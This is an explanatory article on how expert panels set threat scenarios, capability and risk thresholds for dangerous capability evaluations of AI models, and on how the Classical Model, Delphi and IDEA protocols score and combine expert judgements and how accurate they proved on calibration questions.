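# Structured expert elicitation for dangerous capability evaluations: how panels set threat scenarios and thresholds, and how accurate they are

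## What experts are asked to judge when a dangerous capability test is designed

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network or making a biological weapon. Many AI developers have published safety frameworks built on "if-then commitments", which require the developer to add stronger safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a stated level of ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on these evaluations when making decisions about releasing models.

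Designing a dangerous capability test requires deciding which threats matter, which parts of a threat an AI model could help with, what test can stand in for each part, and what result should count as dangerous. No dataset supplies these judgements. Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for getting them from specialists. It covers recruiting the specialists, asking them precise questions, checking their accuracy and combining their answers.

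### From a scenario to a score

A threat scenario describes the steps by which an actor could cause harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine for the research organisation SaferAI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In one, a criminal group gets into a small company's systems through an internet-facing application, steals data, locks the company out of its files and demands money.

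Choosing that scenario was itself a judgement. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), treats a scenario as a combination of attacker, target and method, and standard lists of each gave 560 combinations. To narrow these down, the SaferAI researchers asked whether attacks of a given type are common, whether the attacker could realistically take on the target, whether AI would make a noticeable difference, and whether something similar was already on the list. They worked through several versions with four cybersecurity specialists. The question about AI is awkward because the exercise is meant to find out how much difference AI makes, and a scenario that the panel wrongly dismisses at this stage is never tested.

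The choice of attacker matters as much as the choice of attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous only if it weakens a barrier that keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm. For example, a model may write fluent propaganda, but a propagandist also needs an audience that trusts them, which the model does not supply.

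Next comes the breakdown into steps. SaferAI used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics". The criminal group's attack might run through four of them: initial access (getting in), execution (running its own code), exfiltration (carrying data out) and impact (locking the files). If the group needs every stage to succeed, its overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out:

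P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that the group gets through a stage, given that it has got through the earlier ones. The breakdown matters because help at some stages can raise the total chance more than help at others. Suppose, using invented figures, that the four chances are 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.32. An AI model that raises the first chance from 0.5 to 0.75 lifts the total to about 0.49, while one that raises the last from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 0.36.

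Deciding how finely to divide an attack into steps also takes judgement. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each have a different mechanism in mind, so that the combined figure corresponds to no attack that could happen. A broad question, such as "will this group get in?", lets an expert allow for routes that nobody wrote down.

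Then the panel needs a test for each step, because nobody can let a model attack a real company to see what happens. SaferAI chose two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, each with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair. Neither covers social engineering, which means manipulating people rather than machines, so for those steps the experts had to guess how far skill with code carries over. Once the best models solve nearly all of a test's tasks, its score no longer distinguishes them, and by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues were using results from a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack.

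The last step is to decide which test score matters. SaferAI asked experts roughly how likely the criminal group would be to get through this stage if it had full use of a model, and a given task was the hardest that the model could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. The researchers aimed to ask this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from test score to probability. A threshold is a point on that curve beyond which somebody judges the risk too high.

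Developers describe a similar chain in looser terms. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its tests measure "proxies" and that it sets in advance the performance levels that may indicate a crossed threshold. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires something similar. Providers must develop risk scenarios and can draw on expert interviews, among other sources, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They must also define measurable capability tiers in advance, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

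Even when capability levels are fixed in advance, deciding whether a model has reached one is a matter of opinion. OpenAI says that some of its tests can help rule out dangerous ability but cannot establish it, and that the final decision reflects "a holistic judgment". *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company concluded from early test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, its top level, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The level matters because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the level below, "High", and also requires them during development for a Critical one.

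### Why data cannot settle these questions

For a familiar risk, such as house fires, an analyst can look up how often they happen and how much harm they do. Murray and colleagues found very little data on harm that anyone can tie directly to AI use. Recent biological attacks have been rare, which puts an upper bound on the risk so far but doesn't show what would happen if many more people had expert help.

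Cybercrime is common but poorly recorded. Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, and an estimate of about $500 billion a year in losses worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An analyst estimating how much AI adds to worldwide losses therefore has to start from a total that is uncertain by a factor of ten.

The other trouble is that a test score measures ability, not harm. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm from one type of attack as a product of three things:

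expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. A benchmark is most directly relevant to P, but even there it leaves out much of what defenders do. It doesn't measure how many more people would try if attacks became easy, or whether they would target richer victims, so someone has to estimate those effects using their own judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world.

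### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, such as being able to automate a whole cyberattack. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm. Their example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

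Other industries set numerical risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

AI developers typically have no such figures. OpenAI's newer framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but its cyber tiers describe what a model can do, without giving a probability of harm on that scale. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's High threshold concerns the model's ability, while Google DeepMind's concerns "additional expected harm at severe scale", so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

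Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but, for now, too unreliable to base decisions on, because estimates of AI risk are so weak. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. This approach makes expert panels hard to avoid, since someone has to estimate how much risk comes with a given level of capability.

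Such a panel estimates uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of success, or in expected harm, from access to the AI. In the formula above, uplift is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, and it can come from more attempts, better odds, greater damage or any mixture of these. An estimate of uplift means little without a baseline. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical threats compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Many other frameworks compare a new model with AI systems already in use. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) objects that if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every step looks acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. It also criticises thresholds that don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

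Specialists have to fill gaps like these. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the sensible standard that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons helped turn the wording of company thresholds into study criteria for who may take part, which threats are in scope, and how large a difference counts as material.

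### How structured elicitation differs from a meeting or a survey

The obvious ways to consult experts are a meeting and a questionnaire. In a meeting, senior or confident people sway the others, and the group can become overconfident. A questionnaire avoids these problems, but the experts don't learn from each other, and two of them can read the same question differently without anyone noticing. Neither method normally checks whether the experts are good at this kind of judgement.

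In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues call a procedure "structured" only if its questions have a clear practical meaning, its rules are repeatable and open to review, and there is some way to test the answers against reality. The organisers must also guard against known biases and document what they do. Hanea and colleagues list volcanology, infrastructure planning and political science among the fields where such procedures have worked.

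The Delphi method is the best-known method of structured expert elicitation. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and a facilitator sends each expert the group's answers without names, ideally with the reasons behind them. The experts then answer again, and the cycle can repeat. Because they never interact directly, rank has less influence on their answers, but misunderstandings about a question are hard to clear up. The method was originally meant to produce consensus, though many later users have dropped that aim.

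The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi that lets the experts talk. It runs as follows, in the version that Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, presents:

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. The organisers put the estimates together and show the experts how their own compare.
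4. A facilitator leads a discussion of the differences, including what the words in the question mean.
5. Each expert makes a second estimate, anonymously, and may change the first one or stick to it.
6. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula.

The experts do not have to agree at the end, and the range of their opinions stays on record. To estimate a quantity, such as the number of attacks a criminal group attempts in a year, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. For probabilities, Hanea and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest values before the best guess, so that experts did not fix on one number and then draw a narrow range around it.

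In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the organisers also test experts with calibration questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts who score better on these questions get more weight in the combined answer.

### Whom to recruit, how to check them, how to combine them

A panel can include both domain experts and superforecasters. A domain expert, such as a virologist or a network security specialist, knows how an attack works and where it tends to fail, but that knowledge doesn't necessarily make someone good at quantifying their uncertainty. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, who may know little about viruses but has practice in turning evidence into probabilities. Murray and colleagues found that few people know both AI and the threat.

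The second of those skills is calibration, which is usually illustrated with weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. If it rains on only four in ten, the forecasts were too confident. Similarly, if an expert gives many ranges and is 90 per cent sure of each, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecaster who gave the yearly average chance of rain every day would be well calibrated without showing which days were more likely to be wet.

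Calibration is harder to check for forecasts of catastrophes than for forecasts of rain. Organisers cannot wait for a run of AI-assisted attacks to see whose estimates were right, so they have to judge experts on other questions and assume that performance carries over. Hanea and colleagues believe past performance can be a useful guide. Critics of performance weighting reply that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure.

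That dispute affects how the answers should be combined. Equal weighting counts every expert the same and needs no justification. Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who did better on the calibration questions. If, with invented figures again, one expert puts the criminal group's chance of success with a new model at 10 per cent and another puts it at 60, equal weighting gives 35 per cent. Performance weighting gives 22.5 per cent if the first expert's calibration score earns three times the weight of the second's. With a threshold at 30 per cent, the model would count as dangerous only under equal weighting.

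## How experts' answers are scored and combined

In the Classical Model, an expert's weight depends on two scores, which the organisers calculate from calibration questions (usually about ten). Statistical accuracy measures whether the true answers fall where the expert's probabilities implied they would. Informativeness measures how tightly those probabilities are concentrated.

### Statistical accuracy

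An expert answers each question with three numbers: the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of what they believe. Suppose the question is how many ransomware attacks a national agency recorded last year, and an expert answers 200, 500 and 1,500. That expert sees a 5 per cent chance that the true number is 200 or lower, an even chance that it is 500 or lower, and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 1,500. The three numbers create four bins, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them in these proportions:

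p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The organisers count how many true answers landed in each of the expert's bins and turn the counts into proportions, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical appendix on Cooke's method, gives the formula for the mismatch between s and p:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of questions, and an empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when s equals p.

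The organisers then calculate how often an expert whose percentiles were right would get a T at least this large by chance. If the questions are numerous and independent, T follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of bins, because the proportions must sum to one). The resulting p-value is the statistical accuracy score. A score near 1 means a close fit, and a score near 0 means the expert's probabilities are unlikely to be right. Analysts often treat experts who score below 0.05 as statistically inaccurate.

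The score can be very low even when an expert's medians are almost all exactly right. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, imagine an expert whose median is exactly right on nine questions out of ten. The Classical Model puts a true answer that equals the median in the second bin. If the true answer to the tenth question falls below the expert's 5th percentile, the tally is (1, 9, 0, 0). Each occupied bin then holds twice its expected share, so the sum is 0.1 ln 2 + 0.9 ln 2 = ln 2, or about 0.693. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives T ≈ 13.9 and a p-value of about 0.003.

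This table compares that expert with three others who answered ten questions. The third tally is invented for comparison.

| True answers in each bin | Answers inside the 5th–95th range | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 4, 1) | 8 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| (1, 6, 2, 1) | 8 of 10 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| (2, 3, 2, 3) | 5 of 10 | 10.6 | 0.014 |
| (1, 9, 0, 0) | 9 of 10 | 13.9 | 0.003 |

The expert with nine perfect medians scores worse than one whose ranges missed half the answers, but is perfectly calibrated by the simpler test of counting how many 90 per cent ranges contain the true answer.

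Nine exact hits are improbable. A more likely explanation is that the expert's medians are always somewhat too high, which would also put nearly every true answer in the second bin. A low score makes sense in that case, because nine answers on the same side of the median suggest a bias. The tally cannot distinguish this expert from one whose medians were exactly right, because it records only which bin each answer fell into and not how close it was to the median.

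The table's first two rows, from Hanea and Nane's *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (2021), show a milder version of the problem. The two experts give identical answers except for four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. Those four exact answers lower that expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that readers should give little weight to the difference between their scores.

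Short tests make the score coarse. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should have half an answer in each outer bin, which is impossible, so the highest possible score is 0.83. A score of 1 requires at least 20 questions. In a study of forecasts for the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming and colleagues used 13 questions, for which the maximum is 0.93. The best of their 58 experts scored 0.53, and the whole difference came from a single extra answer outside the expert's ranges. The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation at ten questions. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise because differences in real panels are usually large. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions when a workshop lasts a day or more.

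The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which organisers can easily violate. Suppose five of the ten questions ask about ransomware attacks in five countries in the same year. If attacks rose everywhere for a reason nobody foresaw, a good expert would miss all five and look badly calibrated. Calleo (2026) simulated this effect in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. A test at the 5 per cent level should reject 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts. With 30 fairly strongly related questions it rejected about 25 per cent, and in the worst case, with 100 questions, it rejected 68 per cent.

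Adding more questions of the same kind therefore makes the problem worse. In three social science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The simplest correction replaces N in the formula with the equivalent number of independent questions. But a single set of true answers isn't enough to fully distinguish a bias the experts shared from an unusual set of outcomes, so the correction depends partly on assumptions about which questions are related.

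### Informativeness

Experts could protect their statistical accuracy by giving enormous ranges. The second score therefore rewards them for concentrating their probability. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, if known, and usually extends it by 10 per cent at each end. The score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over that interval:

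I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the interval that the expert's bin k covers. An expert whose bins cover 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the interval scores zero, because their distribution is flat. An expert's overall informativeness is the average of I across the questions.

Hanea and Nane give examples for a percentage, where the interval runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 divides the interval into bins that cover 40, 10, 10 and 40 per cent of it. The formula gives a score of 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.4) + 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.1), or about 1.15. Doubling the width of the range, to 30, 50 and 70, cuts the score to 0.55.

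An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, even though the range is three times as wide as the first expert's. This expert has put 45 per cent of the probability between 15 and 17, which is far from a flat distribution. Informativeness therefore depends on more than how narrow the range is.

The score also depends on who else is on the panel. If one expert names a very high figure, the interval widens and the other experts' answers look more concentrated. For quantities that span more than about four orders of magnitude, as the damage from a cyberattack might, analysts usually make the comparison on a logarithmic scale.

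### From scores to weights

The Classical Model multiplies the two scores. If C is an expert's statistical accuracy and I their average informativeness, the weight before rescaling is

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 if C < α

The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to one. The cut-off, α, is meant to encourage honesty. With it, the product is a "proper" score over a long series of questions, meaning that experts maximize their expected score only by stating what they really believe.

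Statistical accuracy affects the product far more than informativeness does. According to Cooke, informativeness within a panel typically varies by a factor of less than three, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. Suppose one expert has the tally (1, 4, 4, 1) and an informativeness of 1, and another has the tally (1, 9, 0, 0) and an informativeness of 3. Their products are 0.83 and about 0.009, so the first expert gets 99 per cent of the weight. Cooke intends this, because it stops experts from making up for poor calibration with confident, narrow ranges. But any quirks of the p-value also affect the weights. Hanea and Nane say the gap between 0.83 and 0.39 means little, yet an expert who scored 0.83 would get about twice the weight of an equally informative expert who scored 0.39.

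Analysts can calculate the weights in several ways:

- **Global weights** use each expert's average informativeness over all the calibration questions, so an expert has the same weight on every question.
- **Item-specific weights** use the expert's informativeness on the question at hand. An expert who is unsure about one question and gives a wide range there loses influence on that question only. This works if experts can tell where their knowledge runs out. *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*, an American public health study, used these weights.
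- **Optimised weights**, which can be global or item-specific, depend on a search for the best cut-off. The analyst tries each expert's statistical accuracy as α, combines the experts who remain, scores the combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the α that gives the highest score.

Instead of searching for α, Cooke says, the analyst can fix it at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert gets some weight. The search typically gives weight to only one or two experts, which can be hard to explain to the rest of the panel. Cooke responds that the others are not rejected, because the weighted experts already capture what the others had to offer, and the others' percentiles still help to set the interval for each question. However, the search chooses the best-scoring combination with the same questions used to score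 it, which inflates its score. Researchers have to use questions held back from the weighting to test whether performance weights improve accuracy on new questions.

Panels that follow the IDEA protocol need an extra step before they can use these methods, because their experts choose their own confidence level for each range. Hemming and colleagues convert every range to 90 per cent confidence and treat the best guess as the median. If an expert is 70 per cent confident in a range of 20 to 60, with a best guess of 30, stretching the range in proportion around the best guess gives about 17 to 69. The expert never stated those figures, and Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to explain beforehand how they will interpret experts' answers.

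### Pooling distributions or averaging percentiles

Once the analyst has weights, equal or otherwise, there are two common ways to apply them. The Classical Model uses a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions:

f(x) = Σ wₑ fₑ(x)

Here fₑ(x) is the probability density that expert e gives to the value x. Experts supply only three percentiles, so the analyst fills in the rest by spreading the probability evenly within each bin. The alternative is quantile averaging, which averages the experts' 5th percentiles, then their medians, then their 95th percentiles. It needs no assumption about how probability is spread between the percentiles, and the analyst can do it in a spreadsheet.

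Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can give a very different result from an equally weighted linear pool. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90 per cent ranges are [0, 1] and [10, 11]. Averaging the ends gives [5, 6], which is outside both experts' ranges and as narrow as each of them, so it hides their disagreement. An equally weighted linear pool puts about half the probability near each expert's range, so its 90 per cent range covers almost everything from 0 to 11.

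The difference could matter a great deal for a safety decision. Suppose the two experts are estimating a measure of risk, and anything above 8 is unacceptable. Quantile averaging would put the risk well below the limit, while the linear pool would give a roughly even chance that it is above.

Averaging experts' medians can go wrong even when the organisers want only a single best estimate. In an elicitation for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of the linear pool was close to 200, whether experts were weighted equally or by performance. A few very high estimates can pull an average up, but they have much less effect on the median of the pooled distribution.

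The Great Barrier Reef study found a similar pattern in the ranges. Hemming and colleagues divided their experts into eight groups and combined each group's answers by quantile averaging and by equally weighted linear pooling. After a correction for two questions whose true answer was zero, the 90 per cent ranges from quantile averaging contained the truth 76 per cent of the time in the median group, compared with 90 per cent for linear pooling.

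The pools' drawback was their wider ranges, which covered 42 per cent of the span of all the experts' answers, against 24 per cent for quantile averaging. When experts disagree strongly, a linear pool can be so wide that it hardly helps with a decision. Cooke and colleagues call quantile averaging "a very common and rather severe mistake", though other statisticians have recommended it. The case against quantile averaging looks strong for setting safety thresholds, because a wide range at least shows the decision-maker that the experts disagree.

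The distinction disappears when each expert gives one probability for one event. The linear pool is then just the weighted average of those probabilities.

### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

Questions about events, such as whether an attack will succeed, need a different score. The Classical Model has a version for them, but Hanea and Nane report that few studies have applied it, that it needs many more calibration questions, and that the standard software, Excalibur, doesn't include it. The usual choice is the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

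B = (2/n) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the forecast probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain scores 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. Many studies leave out the factor of two, so the scale runs from 0 to 1 and constant forecasts of 50 per cent score 0.25.

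The Brier score is proper, so it rewards honest forecasts, but a good score does not guarantee good calibration. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, compare two imaginary forecasters over 1,000 days. Each gives a 5 per cent chance of rain on 100 days, 15 per cent on another 100, and so on up to 95 per cent. The first is perfectly calibrated, with rain on 5 of the first hundred days, 15 of the second, and so on. For the second, it rains on just one day in each of the five groups with forecasts below 50 per cent, and on 99 days in each of the five groups above. The second forecaster is poorly calibrated but gets a Brier score of 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the first (lower is better).

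The second forecaster scores better because the score also depends on how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones, which this one does almost perfectly. Nane and Cooke treat the result as a reason not to use such scores to evaluate experts. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the second forecaster is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether to carry an umbrella. Their argument is more persuasive for risk estimates, where the probability itself goes into a calculation. If the second forecaster gave a 45 per cent chance to an attack that really had a 1 per cent chance, the estimate of expected harm would be 45 times too high.

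### When calibration and closeness to the truth disagree

Statistical accuracy doesn't reward experts for putting their medians near the true answer. In principle, an expert with wide ranges and distant medians can score well, while one with excellent medians and ranges that are slightly too narrow scores badly. Nane and Cooke analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts and found that the percentage error of an expert's medians was only weakly related to statistical accuracy. A panel could therefore favour different experts depending on whether it wants the best single number or the most trustworthy ranges.

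One response is to use a score that accounts for how far an estimate is from the truth, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. For every possible value x, it treats "the answer is x or lower" as a yes-or-no forecast, squares the error, and adds up the results. The ordinary CRPS depends on the units of measurement, so scores for dollars and days are not comparable. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) removes that dependence and uses the resulting score to build a test of statistical accuracy. This test rewards medians close to the truth better than the Classical Model's test does.

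The CRPS has a weakness too, because precision can make up for overconfidence. In Cooke's example, the true answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One expert spreads their probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, which rules out 30 per cent of the answers. Another spreads it evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, which rules out 60 per cent. Both have the same expected score, about 0.197. Nane and Cooke also found the scale-invariant version less strict than the Classical Model's test, because it is insensitive to medians consistently too high or too low.

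Hemming and colleagues suggest choosing the score according to how the answers will be used. If decision-makers will act on a best estimate and a range around it, the score should measure how close the estimate is and whether the range contains the truth. The Classical Model's score is more suitable if the answers will go into a simulation that draws repeatedly from each expert's distribution, because the whole distribution then affects the result. For a model that multiplies the chances of success at each stage of a cyberattack, the choice depends on whether the analyst enters single figures or full distributions.

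## Expert panels tested on questions with known answers

Performance weighting is worth the effort only if experts differ in accuracy and those who do well on calibration questions also do well on others. Most of the evidence comes from the TU Delft database, a public collection of Classical Model studies that records each expert's answers and the true values. The early studies vary a lot, with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 calibration questions, so recent analyses focus on better-documented studies from 2006 onwards.

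*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gathered 33 expert panels that had been tested on questions with known answers, called calibration questions. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 of these questions. Clients included the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues later extended the collection to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of those experts scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy, and a well-calibrated expert would score that low only about one time in 20.

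Experts on the same panel also differed enormously. Across the 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was on average 890,000 times the worst expert's. (This is a geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out.)

In Colson and Cooke's results, equal weighting still produced acceptable calibration in all but one of the 33 studies, where its calibration score fell below 0.05. A linear pool is often wide enough to contain the truth even when most of the individual experts are overconfident, so performance weighting has more room to narrow the pooled distribution than to improve its calibration.

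### Setting weights on some questions and testing them on others

When Colson and Cooke scored both methods on the questions that had set the weights, performance weighting scored better in 32 of the 33 studies. That proves little, because the method picks weights that do well on those questions. The ideal test would score both methods on the questions the client wanted the panel to answer, but clients usually need experts because the true answers are unavailable, and they rarely become available later.

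Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation, which sets the weights with some of the calibration questions and tests them on the rest. With ten questions, it works like this:

1. Choose eight questions and calculate the experts' weights from those alone.
2. Combine the experts' answers to the other two questions, once with these weights and once with equal weights.
3. Score each combination on the two questions by multiplying its statistical accuracy by its informativeness.
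4. Repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing eight questions from ten, average each method's scores, and divide the performance-weighted average by the equally weighted one.

A ratio above 1 means that performance weighting did better. Using 80 per cent of the questions to set the weights is a compromise. Using fewer makes the weights vary widely and differ from those in the real study, while using more leaves almost no questions to test them on.

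Performance weighting did better in 26 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues repeated the exercise. If the two methods were equally good, 42 or more wins would happen about once in five million tries. The average ratio across the 49 studies was 1.63 (again a geometric mean). The advantage is real, but testing on the same questions that set the weights greatly exaggerates it. In the 33 studies, the average ratio was 3.36 on those questions and 1.44 on the held-back ones.

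The gain from performance weighting came from narrower distributions. On held-back questions, the performance-weighted combinations in the 33 studies were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, which Cooke and colleagues say roughly halves the width of a 90 per cent range. Performance weighting was somewhat less statistically accurate, averaging 0.43 across the 49 studies compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.

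The penalty may be larger than those figures, because each test used only two or three questions. If a combination's 90 per cent ranges contained the truth only 70 per cent of the time, they would still contain it on both of two test questions about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Statistical accuracy cannot fall as far on two questions as on ten, so informativeness affects this comparison more than it affects the original weights. A client setting a safety threshold might not accept this trade of accuracy for narrower ranges, because a range that is too narrow could hide a serious risk.

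A good result on the questions used to weight the experts does not guarantee a good result on new questions. In one study, labelled San Diego, performance weighting scored 0.61 on those questions and equal weighting scored 0.36, but on held-back questions performance weighting scored less than half as well as equal weighting. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts could run this cross-validation as part of each study and use equal weights if performance weighting fails it.

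### Why the gain depends on one very good expert

Cooke and colleagues looked for what distinguished studies with large gains from those with small ones. The average ratio was 2.0 in studies where performance weighting gave all the weight to a single expert and 1.4 in the others. It was 2.1 where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5 and 1.2 where it was lower. The numbers of experts and calibration questions mattered less.

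Performance weighting helps when one expert gives ranges that are both narrow and accurate, because equal weighting would dilute those answers with everyone else's. When no expert stands out, it offers little advantage. It therefore works more by finding one or two exceptional forecasters than by finely adjusting everyone's influence.

A method that depends so heavily on one or two people can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 questions. Analysts tried setting the weights with each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions, and eight experts received some weight under at least one set. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions the analysts left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot show that the particular weights in any one study are right.

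### Are the differences between experts real?

An expert might score well on ten questions through luck, or badly because of tiredness. Cooke and colleagues use the term "random expert hypothesis" for the idea that such accidents explain all the differences between experts' scores. If that were true, ignoring the scores and weighting experts equally would lose no accuracy.

To test whether the differences between experts' scores were due to chance, the researchers randomly reshuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times for every study. For a panel of 15 experts and 10 questions, for example, a computer deals the 15 real answers to each question at random to 15 imaginary experts, so each imaginary expert ends up with a mixture of different people's answers. If the real differences were due only to chance, the imaginary panel should show about the same spread of scores as the real one.

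The real panels looked quite different from the reshuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of its reshuffled versions, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance. Reshuffling was especially poor at reproducing the lowest scores, so the evidence for consistently bad experts is even stronger than the evidence for consistently good ones. Cooke and colleagues nevertheless expect that the differences were noise in about a fifth of the studies.

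The test is good evidence that experts' scores are more than luck, but it doesn't establish that they reflect a general skill. If several questions depend on the same fact, an expert who is wrong about that fact will miss them all. Reshuffling will scatter those misses across the panel, so the original cluster would look like a lasting difference in ability. The test also uses only the calibration questions, so it doesn't directly measure accuracy on the questions the panel was there to answer.

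### When the client wants a single number

Cooke and colleagues also compared averaging the experts' medians with taking the median of a linear pool. On 570 of the calibration questions, averaging medians produced 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool.

The paper overstates these results by describing them as reductions in error of 65 and 46 per cent. If one error is 1.65 times another, the smaller is 1/1.65, or about 61 per cent, of the larger. The errors were about 39 per cent smaller with performance weights and 32 per cent smaller with equal weights. Performance weights therefore reduced the error of the equally weighted pool by only about 12 per cent (1 − 1.46/1.65), and even this may overstate the gain, because the same questions were used to set the weights and measure the error. Most of the improvement came from asking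 experts for distributions and pooling them, which requires no calibration questions.

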